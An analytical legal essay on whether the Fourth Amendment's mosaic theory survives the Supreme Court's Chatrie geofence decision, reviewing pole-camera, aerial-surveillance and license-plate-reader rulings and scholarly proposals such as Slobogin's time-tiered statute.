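The government's second argument relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that Carpenter could not have used a phone without creating cell-site records, whereas Location History was optional and only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt left out how often and how precisely Google would record their location, and that the government might get the results. She also thought the government's argument would cover too much, because sending an email or saving a photo to an online album is optional too, and nearly everything people do on a smartphone leaves information with some company.

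Gorsuch would have avoided both arguments by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which Gorsuch read as personal belongings. Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let users edit, export or delete it, and a Virginia statute classed computer data as property. No other justice joined Gorsuch. Matthew Tokson observes in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that this was almost an ideal case for the property theory, since users control few other kinds of data so fully.

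Gorsuch also asked the majority why following a man digitally for an hour or two invades his reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. Kagan did not answer directly, but her reasoning suggests that the two differ because an officer must choose whom to follow before anything happens, has to stop at the front door, and cannot go back to last month. These limits affect what police are able to do but need not change what they learn. An officer who happened to be behind Chatrie that afternoon might have learned much the same about him.

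Alito treated what the police actually obtained as decisive. They had asked whether Chatrie was within 150 meters of the credit union during the robbery and, if so, where he went in the hour before and the hour after. Alito had written in *Jones* that four weeks of tracking was surely too long, and he now wrote that two hours was "surely" too short to produce the all-encompassing record that had worried the Court in *Carpenter*. He added that the circle centered on a public place, and that a court could exclude any data showing someone in a private one, as the Court had done in *Karo*. The majority pointed out that the circle included the church, and that the second step had revealed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Alito answered that Chatrie could not assert other people's rights.

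Alito thought Chatrie was in the same position under the third-party doctrine as the bank customer in *Miller*. Chatrie had given Google his location in return for a service, Google had used it to sell targeted advertising, and its terms warned that it might share the data with law enforcement. Most account holders managed without Location History, so Chatrie could have too.

### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

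Because the police had a warrant, the Court left open whether they had acted unlawfully. It sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and met the requirement that a warrant state in advance what police may search and take, known as particularity.

Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" of phones, but it did not require them to succeed, gave no criteria for choosing, and did not make them return to the magistrate before requesting more data. The officers at first requested further location data and account details for all 19 phones, and they cut the list only because Google insisted. The Court in *Katz* had refused to accept the agents' own restraint as a substitute for a judge's order, and here much of the restraint came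 from a private company.

Kerr's brief argued that the first step was sufficiently limited in time and space, but said it was unclear whether the second was constitutional. A magistrate's approval may not have added much. The privacy law blog TeachPrivacy (2026) cites an empirical study in which reviewers eventually approved 98 percent of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes.

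The Fourth Circuit had not ruled by October 20, 2026, when the legal news service Mealey's reported in *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* that the court had scheduled argument. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Chatrie may gain nothing, because the Fourth Circuit can reconsider whether the good-faith exception makes the evidence admissible, and NC Criminal Law expects it to decide that it does. Google has also moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Alito gave both facts as reasons for not hearing the case. But other companies still hold location data, and the Supreme Court's decision will normally require police to get a warrant for that too.

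### Does the mosaic theory survive?

On one reading, *Chatrie* ends the theory. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, wrote that the decision may be its "practical end", since courts had struggled to say how much data was too much and two hours is now enough. NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, likewise says that short-term location surveillance no longer has a grace period. If this reading is right, judges should ask what kind of information the police obtained, not how much, because phone location data is protected in any amount and bank records are not protected at all.

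Kagan's account of *Jones* gives this reading some support. Alito's concurrence in *Jones* had accepted short-term GPS monitoring and objected only to long-term monitoring. Kagan, in distinguishing *Knotts*, instead attributed the five votes in *Jones* to the device, which "unlike the beeper allowed remote monitoring". That makes *Jones* sound like a case about a type of technology, in which the four weeks of monitoring were a minor detail.

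The other reading limits the decision to data that follows people indoors, and leaves the mosaic theory available for observation that stays in public. Kagan did not overrule *Knotts*. She repeated its reasoning that a car on a public road is in plain view, and said the case did not help the government partly because it was limited to public roads. She also endorsed *Carpenter*'s view that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, even in public. Her central statement about quantity is that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies to any amount, which does not settle where it applies.

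Officers who glance once at a man's front yard from a parked car have not conducted a search. If courts may not count glances, they must treat six months of watching the same way as one glance. They could hold that neither is a search, but the *Maynard* panel rejected the reasoning that acts which are not searches individually can never add up to one. If both are searches, the public exposure rule is abolished. A judge who wants to avoid both results must set a threshold, which raises the questions in footnote 9.

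Tokson makes a similar point in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026). He thinks the Court was right to ignore duration for stored data, because the police can search a person's entire past no matter which hours they request. But he calls a general refusal to consider duration misguided. Police may photograph a house from the sidewalk, but that doesn't mean they may hide a camera on a utility pole and record the house for months. Tokson hopes the Court will reconsider, so he is arguing more that the theory should survive than that the opinion preserved it. Kerr, in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, remarks that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than at home.

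The second reading fits the opinion better, but only because the case did not involve purely public surveillance. A judge who rejects the theory can still quote the "goes too far" passage against it.

Aggregation still matters, even for phone data. Location History is protected because the complete record would reveal so much about a person. Of the two steps in Wilson's reading of *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* keeps the question of what a type of data could reveal once aggregated and drops the question of how much of it the police obtained. The police took two hours of data from Google, but the test is how much they could have looked up, and the record had no fixed end.

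## Where do courts draw the line for cameras, aircraft and license plate readers?

Cameras on planes, utility poles and roadsides mostly record what anyone in the right place could have seen, unlike phone location data. Under the public exposure rule, taking any one of these pictures is not a search. A court that finds a search must therefore rely on the number of images, or on what police can learn by combining them. This makes these cases a more direct test of the mosaic theory than *Carpenter* or *Chatrie*.

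### Planes over Baltimore

For six months in 2020, an Ohio company called Persistent Surveillance Systems flew planes over Baltimore to help the city's police solve murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Cameras on the planes took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. Weather permitting, the planes recorded around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. The contract limited the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, so a pedestrian appeared as a blurred dot. The company was supposed to keep the pictures for 45 days.

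After a crime, analysts found the dots at the scene and followed them backward and forward in time. In their reports, they could tell detectives where each person or car had come from and gone, and could trace anyone those people had met. Community activists sued, but a federal judge refused to stop the program because the pictures showed only anonymous dots and because the planes did not fly at night, which he thought would keep analysts from following anyone from one day to the next.

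The full Fourth Circuit reversed the district judge by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Chief Judge Roger Gregory explained how analysts could identify a person who appeared only as a dot in the aerial images. They might follow the dot from a shooting to a house, then use images from other days to see where people go when they leave that house. Most people begin and end the day at home and keep to a routine in between, so few people match both an address and a few habits. Police can compare this information with their own records. The contract also allowed the company to connect its software to street cameras, gunshot detectors and license plate readers, and a plate reader could locate a car again after the planes had lost track of it overnight.

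The activists also cited a study of phone records in which four random location points singled out 95 percent of about 1.5 million people. These points don't reveal a person's name, but detectives investigating a crime have other information to match them with. An independent audit, which Gregory described but did not rely on, found that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked people who came and went. In another investigation, they followed a car over three days and listed eleven stops. The auditors also found that the company had kept every picture from the first three months, despite the 45-day limit.

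The Fourth Circuit held that accessing the data was a search that required a warrant. Gregory conceded that many tracks lasted only a few hours. But police had weeks of them for everyone who had been outdoors in the city, and he quoted *Maynard* at length on what repeated trips reveal. His opinion relies both on how long the tracking lasted and on the ability to look back at people whom nobody suspected at the time. *Chatrie* strengthens the point about looking back but weakens the point about duration, because Gregory had read *Carpenter* as separating short tracking from long tracking.

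### Cameras outside the home

Three weeks later, the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the police in *United States v. Tuggle* (2021). Agents investigating a methamphetamine ring in Illinois had fixed three cameras to utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house without a warrant. Together the cameras recorded the outside of the house, day and night, for nearly 18 months. Agents could zoom in and watch live or review the stored footage later, and they counted more than 100 suspected drug deliveries.

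Judge Joel Flaum first held that using the cameras, leaving aside how long they ran, was not a search, since any passerby could have seen the driveway and the front of the house, and cameras are in general public use. (*Kyllo*, the heat sensor case, concerned devices that the public does not generally use.) As for the 18 months of filming, he noted that the Supreme Court had never required lower courts to apply the mosaic theory, and that no federal appeals court had found a search in the long-term filming of plainly visible parts of a home. The Fifth Circuit had found a search in 1987, but that camera looked over a ten-foot fence. The cameras outside Tuggle's house recorded one important part of his life but did not show where he went when he drove away, so the court held that even 18 months of filming was not a search.

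Flaum was evidently reluctant to reach this result. He warned that the *Katz* test is circular, because people expect less privacy from a technology as they get used to it. The government can therefore use ever more intrusive tools without a warrant as long as it "moves discreetly with the times". Alito had noted the same problem in *Jones*.

Dorf on Law's *Telephone Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (2021) described the issue as ripe for the Supreme Court, but the justices declined to hear Tuggle's case in February 2022, as Khabbaz notes in the *Yale Law Journal*. In *United States v. House* (2024), police had filmed the defendant's home for 13 months, and the defendant asked the Seventh Circuit to reconsider its *Tuggle* decision. The court refused because pole cameras, unlike phone tracking, do not create a complete record of a person's movements, according to FindLaw's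 summary.

In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, split three to three on whether federal agents had conducted a search by filming the front of a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for about eight months. All six judges voted to let prosecutors use the footage. Chief Judge David Barron and two colleagues thought the filming was a search, and would have admitted the footage only because the agents had relied in good faith on an earlier decision of the same court. Barron accepted that a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a single moment in front of the house, but denied that this settles the matter for "an aggregation of those moments over many months" (quoted in the *House* opinion, as reproduced in Techdirt's *Seventh Circuit Again Says Long-Term Pole Camera Surveillance Isn’t Unconstitutional*). The other three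 judges thought the public exposure rule still applied, however long the camera ran.

State supreme courts have been more willing to find a search. In *Commonwealth v. Mora* (2020), Massachusetts police investigating drug sales aimed hidden cameras at two suspects' homes, one for about five months and the other for about two. The state's highest court held that this was a search under the Massachusetts constitution and did not decide the Fourth Amendment question. The court protected the suspects even though they had put up no fences, because requiring fences would give more privacy to people who can afford them. It did not extend this protection to footage of defendants away from their homes.

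Police in Colorado Springs filmed Rafael Tafoya's property from a utility pole for more than three months. The camera could see over a privacy fence into his yard, and officers could zoom in and store the footage. In *People v. Tafoya* (2021), the Colorado Supreme Court held that this continuous filming was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though a neighbor might occasionally have seen the same yard. South Dakota's high court had reached a similar result in 2017. Joshua Windham of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, wrote in Reason (2025) that both courts stressed that months of video reveal a household's combined "comings and goings", including when people are usually out.

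The fact that Tuggle's cameras never followed him does little to answer this reasoning. A camera outside a house records one place, but the homeowner returns there every day, and the camera can record when he sleeps, who visits him and when he is away. The woman in the opening example might mind more if a stranger knew that her house is empty on Tuesday evenings than if the stranger knew which shops she visits.

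### License plate readers before Chatrie

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates and stores each plate number with the time and place in a searchable database. One reader records far less about a driver than a camera outside his home does, but a network of readers can connect sightings of the same car from different places.

In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), decided a few months before *Mora*, the Massachusetts court accepted the mosaic theory for license plate reader networks but still ruled for the police. Officers in Barnstable, on Cape Cod, suspected Jason McCarthy of dealing heroin. They obtained about two and a half months of records from four readers on the two road bridges to the Cape, and set up an alert for his next crossing. The court held that a person's movements, "even if they are all individually public, are not knowingly exposed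 in the aggregate", a passage the Seventh Circuit quoted in *Tuggle*. It said that with enough readers in enough places, police use of the records would count as a search in the constitutional sense.

The court held that four license plate readers on two bridges did not reveal enough about McCarthy's movements to count as a search. They showed when he entered and left the Cape, but little about what he did on either side. The court added that readers near homes or places of worship would reveal more than readers on a highway. The threshold therefore depends on both the number of readers and their location, but the court did not say how many readers, or in which places, would cross it.

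Police in Norfolk, Virginia, used a much larger network of 176 readers made by Flock Safety, the leading supplier. *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city is unconstitutional* (2026), a page on the campaign site Ban the Cams, describes the network as 75 clusters. Two drivers sued with the help of the Institute for Justice. On January 27, Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). His reason, as summarized in the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), was that the readers do not capture the whole of a person's movements.

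According to another campaign site, Ban Flock Cameras, the network had photographed the plaintiffs' cars 475 and 325 times in four months. That is about four sightings a day for one car and fewer than three for the other, compared with 101 location points a day in *Carpenter* and a typical 720 in *Chatrie*. Davis was right that the records have large gaps. But in *Beautiful Struggle*, which binds judges in Virginia, the Fourth Circuit had held that tracking can be a search despite gaps if police can fill them in from people's routines and other records. The drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the case was still pending in early October 2026.

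### Rulings since Chatrie

Trial judges have issued conflicting rulings on plate readers since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June 2026. In *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search," District Court Rules* (Reason, 2026), Kerr wrote that *United States v. Riley*, from a federal court in Los Angeles, was the first such ruling he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the Flock readers of Culver City and Carson and got four photographs from each. The judge held that eight photographs could not produce a detailed log of the defendant's movements or reveal his religious, political or family ties.

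*Riley* is hard to reconcile with one part of *Chatrie*. Kagan had refused to make the answer depend on how much data the police took, because they could choose what to take from a complete record. The *Riley* court mainly looked at how much the police took. But it also found no evidence that they could have reconstructed the defendant's comings and goings "in any area". If the eight photographs were not drawn from a complete record, Kagan's argument would not apply.

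On October 1, in *United States v. Kyle*, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma ruled that a deputy had conducted a search when he looked up a car in Flock's database. Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy, had looked up Melisa Kyle's car because it had California plates. According to Reason's *Despite a Notable Victory in Oklahoma, Legal Challenges to Flock Cameras Still Face Long Odds* (2026), he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate. The database returned more than fifty sightings from one month, in several states. Alaniz stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Hill excluded the evidence.

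*Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill held that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time". She granted that the readers are less precise than phone data. She answered the argument that cars are in plain view by saying that phones also move through public places. But phones go into private places as well, an important difference that her answer leaves out and that was part of Kagan's reason for distinguishing *Knotts*. Hill's stronger argument is that the database records every car that passes a connected reader, so police can look up a driver's past movements before they have any reason to suspect the driver.

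Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in November. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to exclude evidence from a plate database. Lewis relied on the rule from *Knotts* about drivers on public roads. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), he wrote that a driver must pass a reader before it records anything, and that each record is only a snapshot. Hill had worried that plate readers could come to resemble a fleet of drones hovering over a city. Lewis replied that a court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities". But the Supreme Court said in *Carpenter* that its rule should account for more sophisticated systems already in development, which gives judges some authority for looking ahead.

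Commentators disagree about where the law is heading. Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases point toward holding such use unconstitutional, and reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew plate reader contracts. Jacob Sullum writes in Reason that almost all challenges have failed. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. Sullum is right about the number of decisions, but courts decided most of them before *Chatrie*, and no federal appeals court has yet ruled on plate readers in light of that case. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, heard argument on July 29, and the Fifth Circuit in early October.

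In a lecture published as Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Kerr predicts that judges will come to treat plate reader queries either as always a search or as never one on public roads. He argues that a rule based on how many cameras a town has would invite police to stay just below the limit. That warning fairly applies to *McCarthy*, and even more to shared networks, because a town with ten readers may have access to thousands elsewhere. Sanders reports that in May 2025 Texas authorities searched 83,000 readers across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion.

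### What explains the results?

In *Tuggle*, the Seventh Circuit found that many courts that had considered the mosaic theory disapproved of it. It quoted a 2019 list by an Alabama federal court, which included three district courts and two state supreme courts among those puzzled by a test based on duration. In a 2022 *Harvard Law Review* study of decisions after *Carpenter*, Tokson found that judges paid most attention to how revealing the data was, how much of it there was and whether people disclosed it automatically. Judges can thus consider the amount of data without adopting the mosaic theory by name.

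| Case | Place watched | Duration | Coverage | Look back before suspicion? | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Outdoor areas of Baltimore | Six months; 45 days of storage planned | About 90% of the city, by day | Yes | Yes |
| *Tuggle* (2021) | Outside of a home | About 18 months | One property | No | No |
| *Moore-Bush* (2022) | Front of a home | About 8 months | One property | No | Court split 3–3 |
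| *Mora* (2020) | Outside of two homes | About 5 and 2 months | One property per suspect | No | Yes, under state constitution |
| *Tafoya* (2021) | Home and fenced yard | Over 3 months | One property | No | Yes |
| *McCarthy* (2020) | Two bridges | About 2½ months | Four readers | Yes | No |
| *Schmidt* (2026) | Roads in Norfolk | Four months of sightings | 176 readers | Yes | No; on appeal |
| *Riley* (2026) | Roads in two cities | Eight photographs | Two cities' readers | Yes | No |
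| *Kyle* (2026) | Roads in several states | One month | National database; over 50 sightings | Yes | Yes |

Duration is the worst predictor of these results. Two months of surveillance outside a Massachusetts home was a search, but the longest surveillance in the table was not. The ability to look back at past records is only a slightly better predictor. Every plate reader system let police look back, and most of the judges still found no search. Pole cameras recorded only what happened after officers had chosen a target, but two state courts still found searches.

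Coverage, meaning the share of a person's movements that a system can record, explains more of these rulings than any other factor. It explains why courts treated the planes over Baltimore differently from the license plate readers on two bridges, and judges gave limited coverage as their reason for ruling that Norfolk's readers and the cameras watching Tuggle's home did not amount to a search. It doesn't explain *Mora* and *Tafoya*, where courts found a search even though each camera covered a single property. The place watched could explain those two decisions, because American courts have long given the home special protection, but by that reasoning Tuggle should also have won.

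The difference between the courts, rather than any fact about the surveillance, explains why Tuggle lost and the suspects in *Mora* won. Cameras filmed the outside of a home in both cases, and Tuggle's ran more than three times as long. The Massachusetts judges were free to interpret their own state's constitution, whereas Flaum was reluctant to depart from other federal appeals courts without guidance from the Supreme Court. *Tafoya* is a little easier to reconcile with *Tuggle* because Tafoya had a fence and Tuggle did not, although Ciraolo's fence had not helped him when police looked over it from a plane.

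*Kyle* is also hard to explain by coverage, at least if coverage means how often the system recorded the driver. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, about half the rate for the more heavily photographed plaintiff in Norfolk. Hill, unlike Davis, had *Chatrie* to rely on, and the database she considered reached across the country. The deputy had no good reason for his query, which may also have made the danger more vivid. But under the Fourth Amendment, courts are supposed to consider whether police had a good reason only after deciding that a search occurred.

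## What are the objections to counting observations together?

Critics of the mosaic theory have attacked its logic, its practicality and the idea that judges should apply it. Most of these objections predate *Chatrie*, which made them less important for phone location data by protecting any amount of it. They still matter for plate readers, pole cameras and anything else that police may lawfully observe once.

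### Can lawful steps add up to a search?

*The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, by Orin Kerr, explains that under the sequential approach, a court judges each step separately. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, the court considers the moving and the writing separately. A search usually happens when police learn what is inside a private space, and officers who stay outside never reach that point, however long they stay. Judge Sentelle made the same point by saying that any number of zeros adds up to zero.

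That arithmetic assumes that the privacy of a set of facts is the sum of the privacy of each fact, but some properties are not additive. In a hypothetical town of 8,000 adults, 400 work at the hospital, 200 sing in a choir and 160 drive a red car. A stranger who knows only one of these facts about an unnamed resident still has at least 160 candidates. If the three traits are unrelated, the expected number of residents with all three is 8,000 × 1/20 × 1/40 × 1/50, or 0.2. Anyone who has all three is therefore probably the only one, so the three facts together probably identify her even though no single fact does.

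This refutes the claim that lawful steps can never add up to something different, but it does not prove that courts should call the result a search. Sentelle's zero referred to legal status rather than an amount of information, so a judge could accept everything about the choir and the red car and still let police combine the facts.

Kerr grants that many small pieces of information can reveal intimate details of a suspect's life, but says that courts used to regard putting them together as good police work. Detectives use steps that are not searches to build the probable cause they need for a search. If those steps together counted as a search, detectives might need probable cause before they could gather the evidence to establish it.

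This is a better objection than Sentelle's. One answer, which Kerr himself mentions, is to require less than probable cause at first and more as the watching continues. Another is that rejecting the theory would be worse. In an early response to Kerr, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called his objections forceful but argued that courts would need some version of the theory to preserve the Fourth Amendment's practical guarantees. It compared adopting the theory to the earlier move from property to expectations of privacy.

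### Which observations belong together?

Kerr's main objection is that courts could not administer the theory. They would have to choose among the standards that Ginsburg, Alito and Sotomayor proposed, and each standard has gaps. For example, Ginsburg asked what a stranger might observe, but did not say whether to imagine one stranger or to pool what all strangers see. Courts would also have to decide whether collecting data is a search in itself or becomes one only when police also combine and analyze the data. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally regulated only the collection.

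The hardest question is which acts to group. Suppose, as Kerr does, that seven days of GPS tracking is a search. The following example combines several of his. State police suspect a woman of selling stolen goods, so they track her car for five days using its built-in GPS, then follow her in person for two more. The next week, federal agents investigating her separately track the same car for five days. Nobody finds anything. Two years later, the state police reopen the case and track her for another three days.

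| What the court counts | Total | Search? |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tracking, with each agency and period separate | 5, 5 and 3 days | No |
| GPS tracking by both agencies in the first month | 10 days | Yes |
| State police only, GPS and watching by eye, in the first month | 7 days | Yes |
| State police only, GPS tracking in both years | 8 days | Yes |
| All GPS tracking, by hours recorded, if the device reports for one hour a day | 13 hours | No |

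The police do the same things in the first four rows, but the answer changes with the grouping. The last row adds Kerr's question about whether a programmable device that records for an hour a day over 28 days has produced 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours. Kagan makes a similar complaint in footnote 9 of *Chatrie*.

A court that counted observations together and found a search would still face questions about remedies, standing and warrants. If police track someone for ten days and the limit is seven, the court could exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. In a Michigan heroin case from 2012, three defendants shared three cars, and investigators had tracked one for two months, one for a few days and one for two days. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a court applying the theory would have to work out which defendants, if any, the police had watched for long enough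 to make it a search. A warrant must also name the place to be searched, which is difficult when the search covers wherever the suspect goes.

Some of the theory's defenders have trusted judges to work all this out. Wilson quotes a better reply from Gray and Citron, who say the Fourth Amendment already requires courts to draw lines that are just as troublesome. In *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society* (2012), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives two examples of time limits the Supreme Court has set, neither of which appears in the Constitution. Police generally have 48 hours after an arrest to get a judge's ruling on probable cause, and they must wait two weeks before trying again to question a suspect who asked for a lawyer.

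These precedents answer the objection that any threshold would be arbitrary. They are less useful for deciding which observations to group together, because it is usually much harder to tell which observations make up one act of surveillance than to tell whom the police arrested and when.

Lower court decisions after *Carpenter* mostly support Kerr. *Masterpiece or Mess* (Fairbanks, 2021) describes how these courts dealt with short periods of phone location records. The highest court in Massachusetts held that obtaining more than six hours of records was a search. A South Carolina appeals court held that obtaining five days was a search, and a New York trial court that obtaining two days was not. The Massachusetts court barely explained why it chose six hours, beyond stressing the value of a clear rule.

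Kerr also predicted that by the time courts had settled how to treat a technology, police would have moved on to another. His prediction has been fairly accurate, since Google had stopped answering geofence warrants before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*.

### Can police know when to stop?

Before she acts, an officer needs to know whether she must get a warrant. Under the sequential approach, she only has to consider her next step, but as Wilson describes the objection, the mosaic theory requires her to guess how a court will later view everything she did.

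A step that was lawful at the time may even become unlawful afterward. Kerr imagines police who learn of a crime on the second day of tracking and continue past the seven-day limit. If a court treats the whole period as one search, it might exclude the second day's evidence because of what officers did a week later.

Alito's answer in *Jones* was that officers who are unsure can get a warrant, but a warrant requires probable cause. For officers who are still trying to establish it, his advice amounts to telling them to stop.

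A fixed number answers the notice objection better. Under Massachusetts's six-hour rule, an officer asking a phone company for records could tell whether she needed a warrant before she sent the request. The court also counted all the data police received, not just the part prosecutors later used, so the need for a warrant did not depend on what happened at trial. The notice objection is therefore strong mainly against vague thresholds, at least for stored records. It is harder to answer for street surveillance, which may build up gradually as several officers watch the same person without knowing about each other.

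Vague thresholds are bad for suspects too. Under the good-faith exception, if an officer crosses an unclear threshold by honest mistake, the evidence she finds may still be admissible in court. Kerr thinks this exception could cover many violations of the mosaic theory.

### What do people actually expect?

Some scholars, including Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) in *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory*, think the *Katz* test should depend partly on what ordinary people believe, which researchers can study with surveys. If people minded a month of tracking no more than a day of it, a theory based on duration would have little support in their actual expectations.

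In one survey that CPO Magazine reported, people viewed location tracking less favorably the longer it lasted. This gives the theory only weak support, because people can dislike a practice and still expect it, and because the respondents were judging employers, social networks and data companies as well as surveillance tools such as plate readers.

Kerr doubts that such expectations are a sound basis for law in any case. Bus passengers know from experience how strangers handle their bags, so the Supreme Court could rely on their expectations in *Bond*. Few people have comparable experience of police surveillance, and many get their ideas about it from television. A popular detective series could then weaken or strengthen the Fourth Amendment by changing how much surveillance people expect.

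Judges have also worried that expectations of privacy simply follow the law, so that a court consulting public opinion would find only the effect of its own rulings. Kugler and Strahilevitz tested this in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* using *Riley v. California* (2014), a unanimous and widely reported decision that gave more protection to the contents of an arrested person's phone. They surveyed census-weighted samples of Americans just before the decision, just after it, and one and two years later. Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the 40 percent of respondents who said they had heard of it, and the increase was gone a year later.

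The study is good evidence that a single ruling does not reshape public opinion. But *Riley* expanded privacy, and the usual fear is that years of surveillance will erode it. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people become resigned to small intrusions, and that lawmakers then treat whatever people tolerate as the standard.

In *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood (2025) analyzed briefs and opinions in Fourth Amendment cases and found that few courts had embraced empirical research. They also cite Fradella's earlier study of 338 federal cases that mentioned social science, in which courts took a negative view of the evidence in 56.1 percent of decisions. In a 2017 oral argument about electoral maps, Chief Justice Roberts called such evidence "sociological gobbledygook".

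The theory's defenders can reply that "reasonable" refers to what people are entitled to expect, not what they predict. Ginsburg and Alito both relied on predictions, so the objection about what people actually expect is a serious problem for their versions of the theory. It matters less for Sotomayor's, which asks how much power the government should have to learn about someone's private life. But a judge who takes her approach must defend a value judgment, and Kerr finds her standard even more ambiguous than Alito's.

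### Should legislatures draw the line?

Even people who want a limit on accumulated surveillance may not want judges to set it. Congress can hold hearings, consult experts, pick an arbitrary number and change it later. Kerr adds that constitutional rulings may discourage Congress from acting. When the Court refused to protect the records in *Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland*, Congress responded with a financial privacy law in 1978 and a law on pen registers in 1986. After *Jones*, however, bills on GPS tracking appeared to stall, although Kerr admits that this proves little.

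His examples also show the weakness of waiting for Congress. Seven years passed between *Smith* and the pen register law, and throughout that time the Fourth Amendment gave callers no protection for the numbers they dialed.

Slobogin drafted a model statute to put the mosaic theory into practice. It defines a search as any government effort to find evidence of unlawful conduct, so watching a suspect on the street is a search from the first minute. The police need a stronger justification the longer they watch, because Slobogin believes the justification for a search should be roughly proportional to how intrusive it is.

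| Total time spent watching a person or place in public | What police need |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | A good-faith belief that watching serves a legitimate law enforcement purpose |
| More than 20 minutes, up to 48 hours | Reasonable suspicion and a court order |
| More than 48 hours | Probable cause and a warrant |

Slobogin took the 20 minutes from the usual limit on street stops and the 48 hours from the rule about arrests. Police would not be able to reset the time limits by pausing the surveillance. The limits would cover watching by eye as well as by camera or tracker, and officers would not need the court order or warrant in an emergency. Police would also need probable cause to get company or agency records that cover more than 48 hours of someone's activities, such as a monthly bank statement.

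These tiers resolve much of the grouping problem because their limits are so low. In the investigation of the woman suspected of selling stolen goods, each period of continuous GPS tracking lasts longer than 48 hours, so the police would need a warrant for each one however a court grouped them. If the device recorded for only one hour a day and only those hours counted, every grouping of the GPS data would fall in the middle tier. The agents who filmed Travis Tuggle's house for 18 months would have needed probable cause after two days and had to show it again every 30 days.

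Low limits would also bar a detective from watching one doorway for half an hour on a hunch. Slobogin expects the emergency exception to apply very often on the street, where events move quickly, but she would still need reasonable suspicion even when the exception excused her from getting a court order. He also concedes that time is a crude measure because it ignores how intrusive a particular search is. Two days of following a delivery van between warehouses would count the same as two days of following a patient between clinics.

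Kerr replied that Slobogin had written a statute without saying how courts should interpret the Constitution. That is true, and it supports Kerr's view that legislatures are better at this work. Fairbanks, in *Eyes in the Sky*, also concludes that the theory is inadequate and calls for legislation. But Slobogin's draft is good evidence that somebody can write workable rules for accumulated surveillance.

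Courts have sometimes written graduated rules themselves. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let police frisk a person for weapons on less than probable cause, at a time when stop-and-frisk was spreading. Brazeal argues in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* that judges facing digital surveillance have neglected the lessons of *Terry* and the cases that followed it.

### Alternatives to a threshold

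Kerr thinks courts should take new technology into account. He argues that they have long practiced what he calls equilibrium-adjustment, in which they loosen Fourth Amendment rules when technology makes crimes much harder to solve and tighten them when it gives police much more power. He compares judges to a driver who presses the gas pedal uphill and eases off downhill to keep a steady speed. He sees the mosaic theory as an attempt at such an adjustment, but an awkward one, because it makes the same technique a search in some cases and not in others.

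Kerr thinks courts should treat a technique as always a search or never one. His model is *Katz*, where the justices did not distinguish short periods of bugging from longer ones. On this view, a court troubled by GPS tracking should overrule *Knotts* instead of limiting it to short journeys. *Chatrie* followed much the same method for phone location data, although Kerr had sided with the government in that case. The method gives police clear notice and avoids counting, but a court applying it to observations in public would have to regulate every observation of a given kind or none.

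Gray and Citron also want a rule that does not depend on the facts of each case. In *A Shattered Looking Glass* they agree with the mosaic theory that quantity matters to privacy, but they would regulate the technology rather than count observations together. As Wilson describes their test, a court would ask whether a tool is capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance, considering what it can do, how widely police could use it and how much it costs. If so, any use of the tool is a search.

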